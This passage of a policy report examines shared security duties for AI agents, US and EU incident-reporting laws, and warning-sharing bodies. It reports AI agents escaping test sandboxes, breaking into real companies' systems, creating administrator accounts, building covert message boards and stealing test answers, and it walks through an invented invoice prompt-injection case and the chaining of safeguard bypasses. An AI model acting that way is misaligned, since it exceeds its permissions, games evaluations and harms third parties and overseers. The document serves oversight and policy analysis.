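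Microsoft also sells products of the kind it recommends. In October it announced features for controlling agents in Microsoft 365 E7 and Project Perception, described in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). These features assess each agent's risk and can block its changes, require a person to intervene or shut it down, according to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). A law based on the framework would push many companies to buy such products. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of it agrees with what government cyber agencies recommend.

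The commercial interest matters more for deciding who pays. Microsoft argues in its framework that safety "cannot rest with model developers alone" and assigns duties to everyone down to the deployer. SoftwareOne (2026) describes a similar division in Microsoft Agent 365, a product for managing agents. Microsoft supplies the monitoring, policy enforcement and audit systems, while the customer configures them and "owns the outcomes" of what its agents do. SoftwareOne, which advises companies on buying software, calls the division reasonable but warns customers not to treat it as settled, especially if the harm comes from a fault in a control that Microsoft supplied.

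### An invoice-paying agent

The OECD reports that in March 2026 Banco Santander and Mastercard announced what they described as Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework. Suppose the construction company now buys an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices, and the parties agree in advance on the following division. The case and all its deadlines are invented.

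| Control | Operator | Evidence kept | Person told | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for planted instructions | AI provider | Invoice as the model received it; filter's result and version | Company's owner of the agent | 15 minutes after a detection |
| List of approved bank accounts, which the agent cannot edit | Company's finance office | Every payment attempted to another account | Finance manager and security firm | Automatic refusal; message within 1 minute |
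| Monitoring of the agent's actions | Security firm | Copy of the action log that neither the agent nor the company can alter | Company's owner of the agent | 10 minutes after unusual activity |
| External stop, which revokes the agent's payment credentials | Security firm, with the company as backup | Time of the stop, who ordered it, payments still pending | Finance manager and AI provider's duty officer | 5 minutes after a serious alert |
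| Recall of payments already sent | Bank | Payment orders and the company's request | Finance manager | Request within 30 minutes of discovery |
| Search for the same text in other customers' traffic | AI provider | Matching documents and affected accounts | Affected customers | 24 hours |

An attacker has taken over the mailbox of the company's timber supplier. At 9:02 the agent receives a genuine-looking invoice for $48,000 from the supplier's real address. Hidden text in the invoice says that the supplier has changed banks, and tells the agent to use the new account and record that a colleague has confirmed the change by phone. The provider's filter lets this through because suppliers do change banks. The agent treats the text as true and prepares the payment.

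The payment system refuses the payment at 9:03 because the new account is not on the list. The system does not read the invoice, so the attacker's wording makes no difference. The OECD calls controls like this deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer, and wants more research into using them with agents. The refusal alerts the finance manager and the security firm. The agent tries twice more with smaller sums, and at 9:07 the firm revokes its payment credentials. The firm does not have to ask the company first, because the company gave permission in the contract.

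The finance manager now phones the supplier on the number in the construction company's own records, not the one on the invoice. The company sends the invoice to the provider, which finds the same text in documents that eleven other customers have received. The provider can warn those customers the same day without naming the construction company.

A mistaken stop would interrupt this company's payments for a morning, so it can safely let an outside firm decide when to stop the agent. The company itself should decide when to restart it, because only the finance office can confirm that the supplier's details are correct. A hospital would be unlikely to give the same firm authority to halt an agent that orders medicines unless staff could take over immediately.

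The table would also make some disputes easier to settle. If the money had gone to an account that was not on the list, the finance office's control failed. If a clerk had added the attacker's account without phoning the supplier, the records would show who did it and when. The filter is harder to judge because no filter catches every planted instruction, so one miss does not prove negligence. The provider could agree to a minimum result in regular tests, so that the parties can check the filter's overall performance after an incident. Otherwise the company should plan its other controls as if there were no filter.

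### Why the layers must be independent

Several controls protect a company much better than one, but only if they don't fail together. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any real product.

Suppose three controls each miss 20% of attacks, and a miss by one does not change the chance that the others miss. The share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, or 8 in every 1,000.

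Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness shared by all three controls, and that the other 95% behave as before. All of the first group get through, along with 0.8% of the rest, for a total of 5% + 0.95 × 0.8%, or about 5.8%. This is seven times as many successful attacks as before. But each control on its own now misses 24% instead of 20%, so a company that tested its controls one at a time might not notice much difference.

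| Controls | Successful attacks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 8 |
| Three controls with the common weakness | 58 |
| The same three, after halving each one's other misses to 10% | 51 |
| The same three, plus a fourth control with the same weakness | 52 |
| The same three, plus a fourth control that misses 20% of all attacks independently | 12 |

Improving the existing controls or adding another of the same kind barely helps here. A mediocre control that works differently helps far more. In the invoice case, the filter and the security firm's monitor could share a weakness because both use the same language model, so wording that gets past one also gets past the other. The list of approved accounts does not have this weakness, but it would if the company let the agent update the list from invoices.

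A person who approves payments may not be independent either. The approver may see only the agent's summary, which may repeat the false claim that a colleague has phoned the supplier. The EchoLeak email instructed Copilot to hide where its instructions came from, and a planted invoice could do the same. The approver needs to see the original invoice and the change of account. Even then, approval works best for unusual payments. PointGuard AI argues that manual checks on routine operations slow work down and produce so many alerts that staff find real threats harder to spot.

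The EchoLeak attack got past Microsoft's classifier, link filter and image rule in sequence. The researchers needed a separate trick for each safeguard, so the three did not all have the same fault, but the researchers could keep trying until they had a way past every one. The calculation assumes that attacks arrive at random. A patient attacker learns which attempts fail, so real layers will often protect less than calculated. Reddy and Gujral also favour controls of different kinds, based on a theoretical analysis. Strict limits on outgoing connections would have stopped the final transfer of data, but instructions to the model and scans of its output would not have.

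Independence can also depend on who supplies the controls. If a company buys its agent, the agent's identity system, the log and the stop mechanism from Microsoft, the stop mechanism might be independent of the agent but still rely on the same login service or administrator account. EchoLeak extracted data partly because one Microsoft product trusted another's domain. Buying everything from different suppliers would bring more contracts and more connections to secure, which a small company may be unable to manage. It could at least keep the log and the stop mechanism with its security firm, under a separate account.

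### Whether providers will accept their duties

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that they are voluntary. PointGuard AI expects that providers will not fully accept the share of controls these schemes assign them without pressure from regulators or the market, and that agreement will take longer than it did for cloud computing. Microsoft's standard cloud model had 28 control areas, six of them shared, and the parties still needed years to agree on it. One proposal for AI has about 100 areas, 30 of them shared.

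CoSAI's framework does not define consequences for a party that fails in its duties, and it advises companies to deal with these in their contracts. The coalition's founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Cisco's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*. However, the framework does not necessarily represent every member's views, so a customer cannot assume from a provider's membership that it accepts the division of duties. Microsoft's "operational responsibility" for Copilot is also not a promise to pay for a customer's losses.

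At present the law may hold the deployer liable first. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot made a customer a promise that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline had to pay the customer $812.02. Such judgments give deployers a reason to demand better terms from their suppliers, though a sum this small is unlikely to change any contracts.

Large buyers have the most influence. A bank or a government department can refuse to buy an agent unless the provider answers the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire, keeps logs for a year and names a duty officer. CoSAI recommends writing the division of duties into suppliers' contracts. According to Zorz, Microsoft wants governments to use procurement to make vendors repair flaws by set deadlines and ship products with secure settings that update automatically. The construction company can't negotiate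 like this and benefits only if the provider puts the same terms into its standard contract, so governments should ask for the terms to apply to every customer.

Audits can check whether a provider does what it has agreed to. The Alliance publishes auditing guidelines with its matrix, as well as a registry where companies can file self-assessments. CoSAI wants cloud companies to supply independent SOC 2 reports and a summary of attempts to break into their systems, and model developers to supply the results of tests by simulated attackers. An outside audit is worth more than a self-assessment. But a model update can make the audit's findings obsolete, so the contract should require new tests after important updates as well as an annual report.

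Insurance premiums could reflect how well each party carries out its duties. An insurer might charge the construction company less if the agent cannot edit the list of approved accounts and an outside firm has tested the stop. It might also sue the provider to recover what it paid the customer, if the contract makes clear that the provider was responsible for the control that failed. Insurers would need good records of past incidents to set such premiums, and companies have little reason to publish them voluntarily. Until insurers have those records, they will probably ask general questions about AI security and exclude some losses, which would leave the customer worse off.

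## Incident reporting laws and what regulators learn from them

Companies have little reason to publish their own failures, so three American states now have laws requiring AI developers to report the worst ones. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was due to take effect the same day, with most of its operational duties following by 2028, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026). The three laws' definitions of a reportable event are nearly identical, and so narrow that OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion into Hugging Face.

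### Who must report, and what counts

The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only "large" ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, can be fined for not reporting. Deployers have no duties under these laws, so Salesloft and the construction company with the email assistant would not have to file a report.

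The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, the bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
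2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

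A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

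The Binance theft would probably not have qualified, although the $6.3 billion loss was six times the threshold and the laws count intangible property. People directed the theft, so even if the hijacked tool ran on a frontier model, the model did not commit the crime unsupervised.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
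| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
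| First annual summary of reports | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies an independent audit as Illinois's most distinctive addition. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to audit their safety framework and related publications. The framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, but the law does not specifically require the auditor to check whether the company reported them.

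### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition in July, when little was public beyond the two companies' first statements. They ruled out the first three kinds of incident because each requires actual harm of a kind that did not occur. Only the fourth could apply, and only if all its conditions were met. OpenAI has since described the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was very likely large enough to count as a frontier model.

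Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The facts published in August are ambiguous. Agents had created an administrator account, and after OpenAI removed their message board they made another out of folder names. They also believed the test would check how they had reached their answers, which suggests some may have wanted a stolen answer to look honest. On the other hand, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the behaviour "not that hidden" and says reasonable monitoring would have caught it. OpenAI's responders did recognise the message board in June.

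One condition is that the behaviour occurs **outside an evaluation designed to elicit it**. The intrusion happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena considered the condition arguably met because OpenAI had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. Their case is stronger now, because OpenAI traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the intrusion, and the LessWrong commentary describes it increasing during training runs.

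Arnold and Llerena considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible damage somewhat, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial harm is far from a disaster that kills 50 people. The August report made the danger look greater, because the agents had regained internet access after OpenAI's repair, taken control of several of Hugging Face's server clusters and read hundreds of secrets in OpenAI's own network. An unsupervised cyberattack is also one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. A prosecutor would still have to connect a search for test answers to possible harm on an enormous scale.

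The August facts therefore make it more likely, but not certain, that the law covered the intrusion. The evidence that the second and third conditions were met looks stronger than in July, while deception is as disputable as before. Arnold and Llerena's broader objection still applies. A company often needs an investigation to find out whether its model deceived it, yet reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

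New York's original law would have fitted the case better. According to the National Law Review, its reportable events included critical failures of technical or administrative controls if they also showed an increased risk of critical harm. A sandbox that lets agents reach the internet has failed as a control. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought key definitions closer to California's.

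The OECD's incident monitor uses a much simpler test, which doesn't require anyone to establish what the agents intended. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which is partly AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views, counts the intrusion as an incident because a malfunctioning AI system directly led to a cyberattack.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

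After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real organisations' systems. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's breakdown, in which the six runs made up three incidents and four of the runs affected the same organisation. The earliest incident was in April.

The models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared target to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran these tests with an outside firm, Irregular. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that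 it had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests.

*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the models encountered evidence during the runs that their targets were real, and that each responded differently. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In an assessment that month, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

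On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a similar case in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection was not the cause. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

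Anthropic's four incidents would almost certainly not count as critical safety incidents. They involved no reported injuries or losses near a billion dollars, and Anthropic found no concealment. In the three July cases, the models had no barrier to subvert because the environment was already connected to the internet. A definition that depends on deception therefore misses failures caused by a wrong setting. These failures seem to be the most common kind, judging by the Canadian guidance, which attributes most containment incidents to misconfigured sandboxes.

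These cases are also relevant to shared controls because Anthropic and Irregular divided the work. Anthropic would have had to report a qualifying incident involving its model, even if the mistake was in Irregular's environment. But Irregular may have held the settings and network records that an investigator would need. Their contract could have named one company to check the internet connection before each run and required the other to confirm the result.

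Under the state laws, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident must tell the state, but has no duty to tell the company its model broke into. Late discovery can also delay a warning. Anthropic found the April incident only in its July review, so it could not have warned the affected organisation for about three months.

### The case for reporting near misses

All these break-ins breached someone's security, so they were more than near misses. But near misses came before the intrusion into Hugging Face, and the state definition excludes near misses unless they fall under its fourth category. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses a working definition of "incident" that includes near misses, in line with safety research in other industries.

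OpenAI's responders understood on 27 June that agents in a closed test were gaining unauthorised access to the systems around them. If the law had required OpenAI to report such cases within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 30 June, nine days before the first action in Hugging Face's replay of the attack. With California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, while agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

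An early report might not have prevented the intrusion, because a state office cannot halt a test and might not have read the report that week. The benefit to other developers is clearer. Anthropic found its own cases within nine days of OpenAI's public disclosure. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates those cases from April to July. A warning at the end of June could therefore have led Anthropic to search its records before the last case occurred, if the state had passed the warning on.

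A duty to report near misses works only if companies notice them. Anthropic did not notice its April incident at the time, and fewer than one in 20,000 of the test runs it reviewed involved a break-in. Occasional spot checks would probably miss something so rare. The duty would be much more useful if companies also had to search their test logs regularly for connections to outside systems.

Too many reports would also be a problem. Models under test try forbidden things very often, and a regulator would learn little from a separate notice about each failed attempt. Companies could instead report the total number of failed attempts every few months. An agent's escape from a closed environment deserves its own report within days, even if the agent does nothing harmful outside.

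### What a report tells the state

The official form for reporting a critical safety incident is short. It asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already contained most of this, but not the dates of the attack.

Arnold and Llerena list questions a regulator would need answered, including how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. They also ask how quickly it warned those affected and when it planned to restart testing. OpenAI's August report answered many of these questions, including the one about earlier warnings. But OpenAI published it voluntarily, five weeks after its first statement, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent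 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still found matters that the company had not disclosed.

The state laws allow developers to amend a report when they learn more, but do not require it. New York has the best chance of getting fuller accounts, because its office can make rules on additional reporting, including information after a critical safety incident. The office could require a second report with a timeline and a cause. It is less clear whether it could also demand reports of near misses, but the wording on additional reporting is broad enough to argue that it could.

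All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. This protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use, but it also means outsiders cannot use such requests to find out whether OpenAI reported the July intrusion to California. The states may pass reports to other government bodies. None of the laws expressly provides for warning the victim or other AI developers, whose test environments may have the same fault.

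The annual summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. With so few frontier developers, any account detailed enough to help other companies might reveal whose incident it was, so the summaries will probably be vague. California's first summary is due in January 2027, and if nobody has reported a qualifying incident, it may contain very little about a year with several serious break-ins.

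Regulators may learn more from another duty, which requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These could cover a research model that the company never releases, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may assess their models less thoroughly, or not at all, if a law requires them to share assessments but sets no minimum standard. They also criticise restrictions in some state laws on sharing the results, because the federal government would be better placed to judge a threat to national security.

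Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a victim can report an attack to the state itself. An office that received evidence from both Hugging Face and OpenAI in July could have connected the two reports. But Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it, so it would have had difficulty showing that the event met the definition of a critical safety incident. The states are also required to review only reports from developers, not those from the public.

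New York's law could even encourage the parties to blame each other. It expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as a way for companies to limit their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. The distinction is reasonable, since OpenAI did not write the flaw in JFrog's software. But if the state hears only from the developer, it gets one side of the dispute. Asking each company named in a report for its own short account would be an easy improvement.

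### European duties and overlapping notices

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold, with no minimum of 50 victims or a billion dollars. It defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

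Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must normally report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. They have 10 days if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so this duty will have little practical effect before then.

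Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models recommends a first report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. The July intrusion fits that description far more easily than the American description, although OpenAI could dispute whether the rules applied to a research model it had never offered for sale.

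European reports could also help American authorities. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

A single breach can also trigger several other notices. Suppose the construction company has a branch in Germany, and its email assistant sends an attacker the branch's payroll file. The EU's data protection law normally gives the company 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority. If the AI provider was processing the data on the company's behalf and discovers the breach first, it must tell the company without undue delay. The American AI laws don't require providers to warn customers in this way.

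If the same thing happened at a hospital covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and counted as a significant incident, the hospital would also have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and usually a final report a month later. Its staff could then be writing to two authorities while still trying to stop the assistant. Both authorities have a legitimate reason to ask, but much of the information they asked for would be the same.

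### Proposals for a better reporting system

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed an incident regime modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing a frontier AI system, a provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. The case might claim, for example, that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The provider would have to report any event that weakened a claim in the case, which would count as an incident, within 24 hours.

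This avoids having to prove deception or wait for harm. If OpenAI had claimed that agents in its sandbox could not reach the internet, the first unauthorised connection in May would have disproved the claim. But a company could respond with claims too vague for any event to clearly weaken, so somebody would have to review the case beforehand. Ortega also limits the proposal to publicly deployed systems, which would exclude the research model behind most of the July damage. Ortega acknowledges that companies could write such cases for internal use too, and after July that extension seems essential.

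Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields and failures of safety or security, including those involving unreleased models. Only the most severe incidents would need an immediate response. For other incidents, a company could send a simple notice while it dealt with the problem and a full report afterwards.

Microsoft's December framework, which Smith introduced, separates three activities: mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of weaknesses, near misses and warning signs. According to Zorz, mandatory reports would cover theft of a model's weights, escapes from containment that affect national security, and safeguard failures that were a substantial cause of serious harm to an outsider. A company that deploys another company's model would generally have to report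 the incident. The first notice would be due within 72 hours of confirming it. One government office would receive the reports on behalf of the AI, cybersecurity, privacy and sector regulators.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | What the government could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | 24 hours after discovery | Included if they weaken a claim | Coordinate containment, examine the system and require all relevant providers to make improvements |
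| Arnold and Llerena | Unexpected events, dangerous capabilities, safety and security failures | Fast for the most severe, slower or periodic for others | Included | Investigate and share findings with those who can act on them |
| Microsoft | Three defined kinds of critical incident | 72 hours after confirmation | Protected sharing, separate from mandatory reports | Coordinate a joint response and organise a review afterwards |

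Microsoft's separation makes sense because the people trying to stop an attack need facts within minutes, while a regulator can wait for a careful account. The single office would also spare the hospital from writing the same report twice. But the threshold is high enough that the warnings in May and June would fall under protected sharing, though the intrusion into Hugging Face might count as significant harm to a third party. If that sharing is voluntary, a company that underestimates a warning can still withhold it.

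The 72-hour deadline in Microsoft's proposal starts when the company confirms the incident. New York's can start earlier, once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A slow investigation would delay the report under Microsoft's rule but not necessarily under New York's. New York's wording is better because a company cannot gain time by postponing its conclusion.

Requiring deployers to report as well is useful because they often see the harm first, but it could be hard on a small company that has only its side of the evidence. The construction company could report what its assistant sent and to whom, but the provider would have to explain why the model complied. A workable rule would let the deployer file a brief notice and then require the provider to supply its own evidence.

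Ortega's proposal gives the government the strongest powers, including the power to make every relevant provider fix a weakness found at one of them. That power would have been valuable after the July break-ins, when several companies discovered related problems in their tests. But the proposal would need an agency with enough technical staff to examine frontier models and order the right repairs. Until such an agency exists, combining Arnold and Llerena's wider reporting duty with Microsoft's single office seems more practical.

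### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

A common worry is that companies will hide incidents if reporting them leads to punishment. The state laws partly avoid this problem because they fine large developers for failing to report an incident rather than for having one. However, they also fine developers for violating their own safety frameworks, and a frank report could reveal such a violation. In Illinois, the report goes to the attorney general, who alone can sue for the fines. None of the three laws protects a company from having its report used against it.

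A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to read the definition narrowly, and the fourth category leaves them ample room to do so. The fines are small by comparison. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of that revenue. New York's original law allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Higher fines for concealment would strengthen the incentive to report, but only if the definition were clear enough for a company to know when it must report.

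Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. OpenAI's August report gave critics a detailed list of its mistakes, while a competitor that had never searched its test logs would have had nothing comparable to publish. Mandatory reporting reduces this disadvantage because every developer has to disclose the same kind of event.

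Aviation handles a similar problem by treating honest mistakes differently from concealment. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI laws could similarly bar regulators from using a prompt near-miss report as grounds for a fine, but let them punish deliberate concealment and any harm that follows. A company that reported an AI system's escape from its sandbox could not then be fined for the escape, but could be fined for restarting the test without fixing the cause.

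## Joint bodies for sharing warnings, 2025 to 2026

None of the American reporting laws obliges a state to warn other companies that the same fault or attacker might affect them next. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies each have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where competitors exchange security warnings. The American government first asked industries to set up such centres in 1998. In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies announced several bodies that would do something similar for AI, but most have published far more about their plans than about any warnings they have passed on.

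### How a report becomes a warning

Suppose the construction company belongs to an ISAC when its email assistant sends the company's bids to a stranger. The company's security firm reports the theft to the ISAC that afternoon. The report includes the invoice with the hidden text, the address that received the files, and the assistant's name and version. An analyst at the ISAC checks whether the report is sound, searches other members' reports for the same address and finds it in two of them.

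She then removes whatever would identify the victim, such as the names of the company, its supplier and the employee whose mail the assistant was summarising. She keeps the outside address, a description of how the attacker hid the text, and the permission that made the theft possible. Removing too much would make the warning useless. Without the assistant's version number, for example, other members could not tell whether they were running the same one.

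The analyst labels the warning amber under the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of rules on who may see shared information. Amber lets recipients pass the warning to colleagues and clients who need it. Red limits information to its recipients, green allows sharing within the wider professional community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. In the warning, she tells members to block the address, search their outgoing mail for it and stop their assistants from opening shared drives while reading outside email. Many centres also send addresses in a machine-readable form, so that a member's firewall can block them before anyone reads the warning.

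The centre has little time, so it makes sense to send the address at once and the analysis later. In the first half of 2026, attackers picked up 88% of newly published exploit demonstrations within 48 hours, according to CrowdStrike figures quoted by Riley (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*.

AI incidents only partly fit this procedure. An attacker can reword a planted instruction in seconds, so a warning that lists the exact words soon goes out of date. Quoting the words is also risky, because a member's own AI assistant might read the warning and follow the instruction. Some incidents have no attacker and nothing to block. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that when a model uses access it should not have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish" (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes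 SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

In such cases, other companies need a description of the behaviour and of the setting that allowed it. After OpenAI's alert of 27 June, a useful warning to other developers would have been that agents in a closed test were using a package store as a message board and a way into the surrounding network. The warning could have left out OpenAI's name, though many readers would have guessed it because so few companies run such tests.

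### What the American government has set up

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies defend their networks, published an AI collaboration playbook in January 2025. CISA wrote it with companies and other agencies after two exercises simulating AI incidents. The playbook lists what a company should send CISA after an attack on an AI system, explains how CISA analyses the information and passes it on, and sets out the legal protections for sharing it. The playbook is a guide to an existing voluntary channel and provided no new staff or money for it.

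In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promised an AI-ISAC to share information about AI threats among critical infrastructure sectors such as energy and banking. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, would lead it. It is unclear how much progress the department has made. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, wrote that the industry had no broadly adopted framework for sharing AI failures confidentially, which suggests that the AI-ISAC was not yet providing one. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes another proposal from that month, which would make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency and give the industry access to federal security services.

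The administration moved faster on software flaws. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the clearinghouse coordinates companies' searches for flaws to avoid duplicate work, checks what they find, and decides which repairs and patches come first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) compares the idea to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for finding flaws.

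The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it brings together leading AI developers and providers of essential services. Developers of open-source models also take part, but the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, did not name them. Gold Eagle relies on the government's "existing authorities and resources". The White House said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no figures.

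Gold Eagle could have handled the flaw in JFrog's Artifactory. It is less suited to a report that agents have learned to leave each other notes, because no software maker can patch that behavior.

On 4 October President Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists as members Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Days before the announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White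 House Accord*). The accord contains voluntary commitments on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

CISA was missing from the announcement, Geller (2026) reported the next day in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later it was still absent from public discussion of the task force, and experts warned that without it the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Their concern seems justified, because working with those operators is CISA's main job. Clayton oversees intelligence agencies, which are more used to receiving information than sharing it.

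The task force has three subcommittees, on infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for AI developers' incident reports but adopted no rule or legal protection, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

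A hospital that suspects an AI-powered attack could now reasonably contact CISA, Gold Eagle or the task force, and each might assume another was handling it. Microsoft has proposed a single government office to receive compulsory reports, and such an office would be just as useful for voluntary ones.

### What the companies have set up

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, announced an agreement to share information among its members, who at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covered weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A group this small can share details that are too sensitive to send to thousands of ISAC members.

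OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, so OpenAI could have used the Forum in June to warn Anthropic about agents escaping from closed tests. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI's public disclosure, so it had presumably received no earlier warning through the Forum, or none that prompted a search. The agreement covered only the Forum's members, so it gave Hugging Face no right to a warning.

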